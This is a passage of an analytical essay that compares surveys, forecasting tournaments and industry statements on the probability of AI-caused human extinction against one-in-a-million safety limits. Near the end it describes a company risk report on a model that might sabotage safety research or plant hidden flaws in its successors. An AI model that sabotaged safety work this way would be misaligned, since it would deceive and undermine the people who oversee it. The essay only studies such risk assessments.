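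Self-selection might well be the reason that the mean is 18% rather than, say, 8%, but it can't bring the mean below what a one-in-a-million yearly limit allows over a century. Suppose that, in the 2024 round, everyone AI Impacts invited who is not among the 1,489 would have put the probability at zero. The mean across all 19,874 people would then fall from 18.2% to about 1.4%. This assumption is implausibly generous to the critics, and the result is still more than a hundred times what the limit allows over a century.

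The median is more vulnerable to nonresponse. For the median of everyone invited to fall below 1%, just over half of those missing from the analysis would have to give less than 1%. At most a quarter of those included did. That would be a large difference, but nobody has measured the missing people's opinions well enough to rule it out. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined its survey to explain why, and only twelve did. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

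### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

A more recent study seems to put the danger much higher and much sooner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, they spread their probability over five levels of harm within the next five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

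"Catastrophic" was the top level of the scale. It covered risks that could kill more than a million people, cause more than $100 billion in losses, or do intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Human extinction would therefore get the same rating as a financial loss that killed nobody. Even the threshold for deaths is far below extinction, since a million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive. The 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity, is about 800 times higher.

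The list of risks also shows that the experts were considering many harms besides extinction. In a second scenario, where organisations take pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. One of these was environmental harm, and another was inequality and unemployment.

Readers can't add up the 24 answers either, because the categories overlap. A calculation that 18 risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, give about an 85% chance of at least one would be valid only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in two categories. They also warn that small changes to the definitions of the levels could push individual risks above or below 10%, and that the outcomes they assigned to the same level may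 not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The study ranks AI risks by how seriously experts take them, as it was meant to, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction or the information needed to calculate one.

### Asking a different group

Asking different people can produce a higher number than AI Impacts'. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the lowest answer was 5%. Most people at such a meeting already think the risk deserves their time, and many have made it their career.

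The researchers did not all understand the question in the same way. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and was more concerned about disempowerment. Another said it would not count as disempowerment if humans deliberately handed power to successors who share their values. People who know the subject well may be especially likely to have their own definitions.

A month later, Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after an hour-long public event at Harvard. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk based on the book. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% band.

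| Respondents | Date | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Authors at leading AI venues | December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | None | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

All the respondents were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet the medians differ by a factor of about ten. The difference isn't entirely due to who was surveyed. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, which may have raised everyone's estimates. Kestin and Soares also changed AI Impacts' question by telling people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could, without contradiction, say 50% under that assumption and 5% without it. The Harvard audience chose from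 seven bands, the lowest of which was "under 5%", so a person who thought the risk was one in a million could not report that estimate.

After the event, the Harvard audience's median answer was in the 60–80% band and the mean was 57%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. Answers shifted most among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom gave a higher answer and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them, though ten people are too few to show a pattern.

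## Reading the forecasting tournament of 2022 and the expert panel of 2026

AI Impacts gave most of its respondents no deadline and did not ask them to justify their numbers. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute set three deadlines, defined extinction precisely, and had participants discuss their answers for months before recording the final ones. The XPT's numbers are therefore much easier to compare with a safety target. Since 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In mid-2026 it asked the panel about AI catastrophe.

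### The participants and the four stages

The XPT had 169 participants. The Institute's full report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The other 89 were superforecasters. Hadshar swaps these totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the table in the same post contains answers from 88 superforecasters, so 80 can't be right.

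The Institute looked for experts in research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter, so the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Recruitment may therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups' answers.

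Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, doubted the experts' technical knowledge. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and according to the full report, the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

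Karger described the tournament's four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview. Participants first made forecasts alone. The Institute then put them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, with the experts' fields mixed, to discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. The Institute stopped accepting changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

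In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that they could still be wrong. He counts 59 questions in the tournament. Every participant had to answer the ones about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI spending and the future of democracy. Although the tournament lasted months, participants therefore spent far less time than that thinking about AI extinction.

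### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Forecasting contests usually reward whoever gave the most accurate probability once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. The Institute offered prizes for good written explanations, and for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will answer. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted the answers of the experts and the superforecasters.

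Suppose two participants, Ana and Ben, are forecasting AI extinction by 2100. Ana's own estimate is 0.1%, and she predicts medians of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the AI experts. Ben's own estimate is 10%, and he predicts 5% and 15%. The real medians were 0.38% and 3%, so Ana's predictions are closer and she gets the higher score. Ben's own estimate doesn't directly affect his score, so he would have scored the same as Ana if he had kept his 10% but predicted 0.5% and 4%.

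The method depends on participants expecting one another to be careful. If Ana thinks the superforecasters will study the evidence and get close to the truth, she has to study it too to predict their answer. But if she knows that they usually give low probabilities to dramatic events, she could also do well by predicting a low median without thinking about AI at all. The method also doesn't penalize an error that everyone shares, since a forecaster who correctly predicts the error is rewarded for it.

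### The final medians

Hadshar gives these final medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

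The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. This is the only extinction figure in the table that meets the limit of one in a million per year. It does not meet the stricter limit of one in 100 million per year, which would allow about one in 12 million over the eight years from 2022 to 2030.

The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is 300 times their figure for 2030, and their figure for 2100 is 3,800 times as high. They probably thought that AI capable of causing extinction would almost certainly not exist by 2030. If so, their one-in-a-million answer for 2030 is mainly a forecast about timing and indicates very little about how dangerous they expected such AI to be once built. A mistake about timing would also affect this answer the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants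 underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

Scoring may not have helped here either. Forecasts for 2030 come due soon enough for the Institute to score them against events, but it can score extinction forecasts only if people survive, and in that case a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. A participant who wanted only to maximise their score would have no reason to answer above zero.

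The gap between the two groups shrinks over longer periods when measured as a ratio but grows when measured in percentage points. The experts' median for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100, while the difference rises from 0.02 percentage points to about 1 and then 2.6. The ratios are more useful for judging the forecasts against a one-in-a-million limit, because both groups' medians for 2030 would round to zero in whole percentage points, yet only the superforecasters' meets the limit.

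For superforecasters, extinction was also much less likely than catastrophe. Their median probability of extinction was about 1% of their median probability of catastrophe by 2030, and 18% of it by 2100. To explain why, one team wrote that two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes have about ten thousand members. The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so those tribes alone could prevent extinction. Other participants replied that an AI system would not have to hunt people down. It might kill everyone as a side effect of, for example, removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

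Published estimates from outside the tournament vary even more. Those Hadshar lists for comparison run from 0.0005% to 10%, though most cover existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, and their deadlines range from 2070 to 2120. The lowest would meet the one-in-a-million limit, so some informed estimates are lower than the tournament's medians.

### The participants who best predicted the others

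The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates than the rest. For AI extinction, the medians of the top-scoring fifth of each group were:

| Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| Best-scoring AI experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the 3% given by AI experts as a whole. Estimates of catastrophe by 2100 differed proportionally less. The best-scoring experts gave 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI experts, and the best-scoring superforecasters gave 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for all the superforecasters.

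If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, these lower numbers deserve more weight than the headline medians. Hadshar notes some evidence of this for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it holds for forecasts decades ahead. The 0.24% is also the median of only five answers, so it is the third-highest answer, a single expert's estimate.

A low estimate may itself have helped people score well. People often assume that others think much as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that participants who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who believes the risk is 20% and makes this mistake will score poorly even if 20% is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would favour people whose estimates were close to the medians, and the best-scoring superforecasters were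 well below the superforecasters' median.

Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters form a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have known one another's views.

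Even the lower forecasts exceed the one-in-a-million limit over the whole period. The best-scoring superforecasters' 0.088% by 2100 is about eleven times what the limit allows, but their 0.002% by 2050 is slightly below the 0.0028% allowed by then.

### Assuming powerful AI by 2070

An estimate of AI extinction combines the chance that very powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. In a follow-up survey, the Institute tried to separate the two by asking participants to assume that such AI exists by 2070, using two definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI meant that the world economy grows in a single year to more than 115% of its previous peak.

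| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row differs from the headline medians because it includes only the 78 superforecasters and 21 AI experts who also answered the follow-up survey. The superforecasters' median for 2100 rose more than fourfold when they assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070. The experts' median tripled when they assumed AGI and rose by half when they assumed transformative AI.

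Hadshar presents these as increases in the risk of extinction from AI, but the wording changed between the two surveys. The tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction. The follow-up told people to assume AGI by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction, without specifying a cause. In the tournament, the median probability of extinction from *any* cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts from all fields. Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same figures, 1% and 6%, in the follow-up. Participants who took the new question literally may therefore not have raised their estimates.

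If everyone did read the question as being about AI, we can check whether the medians could be one person's beliefs. Someone who puts the risk at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, and at 0.225% overall, can't give AGI by 2070 more than a 22.5% chance. Yet Karger said the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system by 2060, and the experts by 2046. The answers may still be compatible, because the tournament defined "advanced AI" differently from AGI, and the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to another. But the apparent conflict is a reason not to combine separate medians into a detailed model of what "the superforecasters" believe.

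The conditional answers are most useful to someone with a firm view of when AGI will arrive. For a reader who is confident that it will come well before 2070, the superforecasters' 1% is more relevant than their 0.38%. The 0.38% is poor evidence of safety for a developer who tells investors that AGI is a few years away, because the superforecasters may have expected AGI to arrive late or not at all.

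### Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

The superforecasters' medians for other dangers give a sense of scale:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Natural events such as asteroid impacts | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

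The pathogen figures come from the follow-up survey, because the Institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens in the tournament could spread dangerous information. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war would leave survivors in places nobody had a reason to bomb, whereas an AI system might go on to kill the people there.

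The superforecasters' estimate of 0.0043% for natural events meets the one-in-a-million limit. The experts gave almost the same figure, although they put extinction from nuclear war at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' number. Both groups were therefore willing to give very low probabilities, and they agreed when they had a long record of past events to consult. Both groups' estimates for natural events also fit the evidence from the long survival of the genus *Homo*.

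The superforecasters' extinction figures for the separate causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for any cause. Other dangers could make up the difference, and medians don't have to add up the way one person's probabilities do. Some people may also have written 1% because it was the smallest number that felt natural. Whatever the reason, the superforecasters' extinction estimates are too rough for a factor of two to mean much. Even their lowest median for AI extinction by 2100, the best scorers' 0.088%, is more than a factor of two above the one-in-a-million limit.

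The superforecasters gave AI high priority even though they put its risk at 0.38%. When the Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When it asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave AI the second-largest share in their final answers, behind nuclear weapons.

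### LEAP's ninth wave

LEAP surveys a larger and broader group of experts than the XPT did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

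The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, but did not ask about extinction. Experts answered for two scenarios, described briefly in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). By 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

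| Median expert's probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. This makes sense because the scenarios only describe progress up to 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then can still expect AI to overtake people in 2040, and their 2% for 2100 would include that risk.

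In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

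The Institute's summary of the wave gives no superforecaster or public medians for the 10% catastrophe, but it does for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest probability of the three groups, so their low extinction estimates in 2022 probably don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The Californian and New York laws use about the same threshold of 50 deaths to define a catastrophe. A catastrophe in the main question would kill about 16 million times that many people.

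Experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. Their median estimate for 2100 was 15% if AI progresses rapidly. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and about 30% if progress is slow. But the experts disagreed about what counts as AI causing a catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others saw nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate dangers. If an AI system gave a general bad advice and a nuclear war followed, some experts would probably count the deaths under AI and others would not.

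### Comparing 2026 with 2022

LEAP's question uses the same threshold and three dates as the XPT's, so the two sets of answers can look like a trend. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 without assuming anything about progress. In 2026, experts gave only 10% even when told to assume that AI would equal the best humans by 2030. Their estimate for slow progress was 2%, almost the same as the superforecasters' estimate in 2022.

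The difference between the 2022 and 2026 forecasts doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 figure comes from 30 AI specialists, in a tournament where many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's panel is about ten times larger and includes economists and policy researchers. The 2022 participants had also spent months debating in teams. The forecasts for 2030 cover different periods, about eight years in the XPT and four and a half in LEAP. To measure a change in opinion, the Institute would have to ask the same kind of people the same question under the same conditions.

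Comparing the answers also requires a single number for 2026, which depends on how likely each scenario is. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress by 2030, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The experts were forecasting what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. If we treat those shares as probabilities and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. That is higher than the superforecasters' estimate in 2022 and lower than the AI experts'. The calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and the experts may have changed their minds about the scenarios since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)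 describes how the Institute asked the panel again in the spring of 2026 when it expected rapid progress.

LEAP's answers don't give a probability of extinction, but we can calculate how rarely a catastrophe would have to end in extinction for the one-in-a-million limit to hold. The limit allows an extinction risk of about 0.0074% from 2026 to 2100. If the risk of catastrophe is 2%, no more than one catastrophe in 270 could end in extinction. If it is 10%, no more than one in about 1,350 could. In 2022, the superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was between a fifth and a sixth of their median for AI catastrophe, and the AI experts' was a quarter.

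## Reading estimates from inside AI companies

AI Impacts' surveys probably miss many researchers at the leading AI companies. Their estimates would be useful because they work with models the public hasn't seen yet. To learn how dangerous these researchers think AI is, readers have to rely on interviews, social media posts, second-hand accounts of what staff believe, and risk ratings in company documents.

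### Numbers that company leaders have stated

Interviewers usually ask for a "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use it for literal extinction, and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" on stage in Washington on 17 September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two numbers add up to 100%, so either Amodei was ignoring middling outcomes or "badly" covers everything he wouldn't call very good. Either way, we can't tell how much of the 25% is extinction. He also gave no date.

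Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that, five months later, Russell described AI's creators as saying that their technology will "kill every single person on Earth with a 25% probability". The number matches Amodei's, but Amodei didn't say it was the probability of extinction. He may believe that extinction accounts for most of the 25%, or for very little of it. To fit a limit of one in a million per year over a century, extinction would have to account for no more than one part in 2,500 of the 25%.

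Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, once gave a number for extinction, or something very close to it. On a podcast in September 2024, he predicted an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% risk of "human annihilation", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). By the end of October, he was giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", a vaguer outcome, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (2024). Annihilation is one way for AI to go bad, so the chance of AI going bad must be at least as high as the chance of annihilation. Only the top of Musk's later range is consistent with his earlier estimate. He may have changed his mind within seven weeks, but it seems more likely that he was using both phrases for the same loosely imagined disaster. Journalists were still quoting his 20% two years later.

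The 10% that people sometimes attribute to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, came from his interviewer, Lex Fridman. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman puts his own probability of AI destroying human civilisation at about 10% and asks for Pichai's. Pichai gave no number in the interview, which PPC Land (2025) dates to 5 June 2025. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a high risk would drive humanity to unite against it.

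Pichai was talking about both the risk if people carry on as they are and the risk once they have reacted. A safety target limits the probability that extinction happens, so it applies to the risk after the reaction. Pichai seems to think that risk is fairly low, but "optimistic" could mean 5% or 0.0001%. His argument also depends on people noticing the danger in time. If everyone found the argument reassuring, the pressure to react would disappear.

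Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as did one of the company's co-founders and a board member. Readers also can't infer a probability from a signature, because the XPT's superforecasters gave AI high priority despite their low estimates, and a person who thought as they did could sign in good conscience. Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He might have changed his position because he came to think the risk was lower, or that licensing was a poor way to reduce it.

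Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, is one leader who is not alarmed. He considers any estimate a wild guess but says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", another event that nobody has defined.

The statement that comes closest to answering a forecaster's question is from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team but is below the company's top level. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both posts.

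| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | September 2024 | "Human annihilation" | 20% | None reported |
| Elon Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | None reported |
| Sundar Pichai | June 2025 | Destruction of human civilisation | No number | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | Ten years |

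Hubinger wrote the statement himself and named an outcome and a deadline. A limit of one in a million per year allows 0.001% over ten years, so his figure of "above 10%" is more than ten thousand times the limit. That figure is a lower bound, since someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both have written it. It is also one man's opinion, and it became famous because it was frightening. A colleague who thought the risk was 0.1% would have had little reason to join in, and few people would have shared that colleague's post.

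### Whether insiders exaggerate

Critics have long regarded such statements as advertising. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it may hope for regulation that keeps competitors out. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), some people read Hubinger's post that way because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Others thought the post was a public relations blunder.

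Coxon claimed the opposite, that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Russell similarly told NDTV that chief executives say privately that they wish they could stop, and that one considered a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would get governments to regulate. The public numbers are too high if the critics are right and too low if Coxon and Russell are. Outsiders have no sensible way to correct for either because they can't check the private remarks.

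A modest exaggeration wouldn't change the result of the comparison with a safety target. If Hubinger had multiplied his real estimate by ten for effect, the real one would still be above 1%, more than a thousand times what the one-in-a-million limit allows over a decade. The advertising objection is stronger if the speaker made the number up, because an invented number isn't evidence of anything, however high it is.

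Speakers may also be sincere but not mean their figures literally. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

Uncertainty is a poor reason to discount a 10% estimate. If a researcher finds two views of AI equally convincing, and the chance of extinction is 20% on one and practically zero on the other, her overall probability is 10%. She would need to be 99.99% confident in the reassuring view for her answer to fall to 0.002%. Her 10% is a problem only if she uses it to mean "I have no idea" and would have been equally happy to say 1% or 40%. Interviewers could find out by asking whether she would accept those numbers too, but they usually don't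 ask.

### Second-hand reports of what staff believe

The highest reported figure for AI company staff comes from Russell's talk in New Delhi in February 2026. He said he had spoken to engineers at the leading companies "who think it's now 60 or 70%". Mint describes this in one sentence as the risk of human extinction and in the next as the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Russell did not say how many engineers he had spoken to, which companies they worked for, what he had asked them or what period their estimates covered.

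With so little information, the remark shows only that some engineers hold this view. In a company with 1,000 engineers, 990 might put the risk at 1% and ten might put it at 65%. Russell could talk to a few of the ten, who have the most reason to seek out a famous critic of the industry, and truthfully report what they told him. The mean estimate across the company would be about 1.6%, which is far above either reference limit but well below 60%.

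Russell doesn't seem to base his argument on the figure either. He concluded that the industry is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", which implies a risk of 10% to 50% given his usual extinction limit of one in 100 million. He used the same range in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, where he said that the heads of five companies estimate a 10%, 20%, 30% or even 50% chance of extinction *if they succeed* in building superintelligence. An executive who thinks the company has an even chance of succeeding, and that only success could cause extinction, would halve the number to get an overall probability. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% are both well below 50%, so the 50% figure depends on what Russell has heard elsewhere.

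Estimates from named employees are better evidence than anonymous ones. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them when Smartmania wrote about the series. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

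Palisade acknowledges that these people aren't a representative sample. It approached them through its own contacts, most who agreed had something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. Working on safety could bias people in either direction. Someone who thought the danger was negligible would be unlikely to choose the job, and someone who thought it was hopeless might quit. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

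Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. The difference may not come from senior employees knowing more, which is what would make it important. Many of the most senior people at a company like Anthropic joined early, when strong concern about AI was a common reason to join, so they may have been worried before they had seen anything their junior colleagues hadn't.

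Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow AI development. This is much broader evidence of concern than a dozen interviews. But people can sign such a petition because they worry about cyberattacks, unemployment or a 0.5% chance of extinction, and signers weren't asked for their reasons.

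No survey seems to have asked a representative sample of staff at the leading laboratories for a probability of extinction. The closest is the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which included researchers from industry. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the share naming existential risk as their greatest worry was consistent between industry and universities, which suggests that working for a company doesn't by itself make people think about extinction first. However, "industry" includes many firms that don't build frontier models. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking all its technical staff the XPT's question anonymously and publishing every answer. This would be inexpensive, but the results could bring unwelcome publicity.

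### "Very low" and "low" in company documents

Companies also publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

In an October 2025 pilot report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model acting on its own and against its developers' intentions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research or planting hidden flaws in its successors. Anthropic called that risk very low but not completely negligible, and didn't give a probability. It supported the judgement with arguments about the model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and the company's monitoring.

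If the 2026 ratings keep that meaning, they differ from an extinction estimate in outcome, cause and period. The outcome is broader, because a catastrophe can leave most people alive. The cause is much narrower, because a rating of one model leaves out other companies' models, models that don't exist yet, and people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The period isn't a fixed number of years, and is presumably the time the model is in use. Even a precise number for Claude Opus 5 would therefore cover only one contribution to the worldwide yearly risk that a one-in-a-million limit applies to.

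This also explains why Hubinger's view doesn't contradict the ratings his employer publishes. He expects the danger to come from superintelligence within ten years, and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. A person can believe that this year's model is very unlikely to cause a disaster and that one of its successors may well kill everyone. A developer who cites a "very low" rating for a current model therefore doesn't rebut Hubinger, whose concern is about later models.

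The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic considered the risk from the later model higher, or was less sure that it was small, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk is rising slowly or fast. Anthropic could have used the same words whether its estimate had doubled from 0.001% to 0.002% or risen a hundredfold from 0.01% to 1%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly avoid rating the overall risk, even in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for what a model can do, and neither assigns a probability to catastrophe. A model below a threshold could still contribute to a disaster that no threshold covers, and good safeguards might make a more capable model quite safe.

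Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026, said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to "an acceptable level". He didn't put a number on that level, so his colleagues can't tell how far he thinks the industry is from reaching it.

### How much a probability word can cover

British intelligence analysts faced the same difficulty with words like "unlikely", and they now use a published scale, the Probability Yardstick, which ties each phrase to a range:

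| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to 100% |

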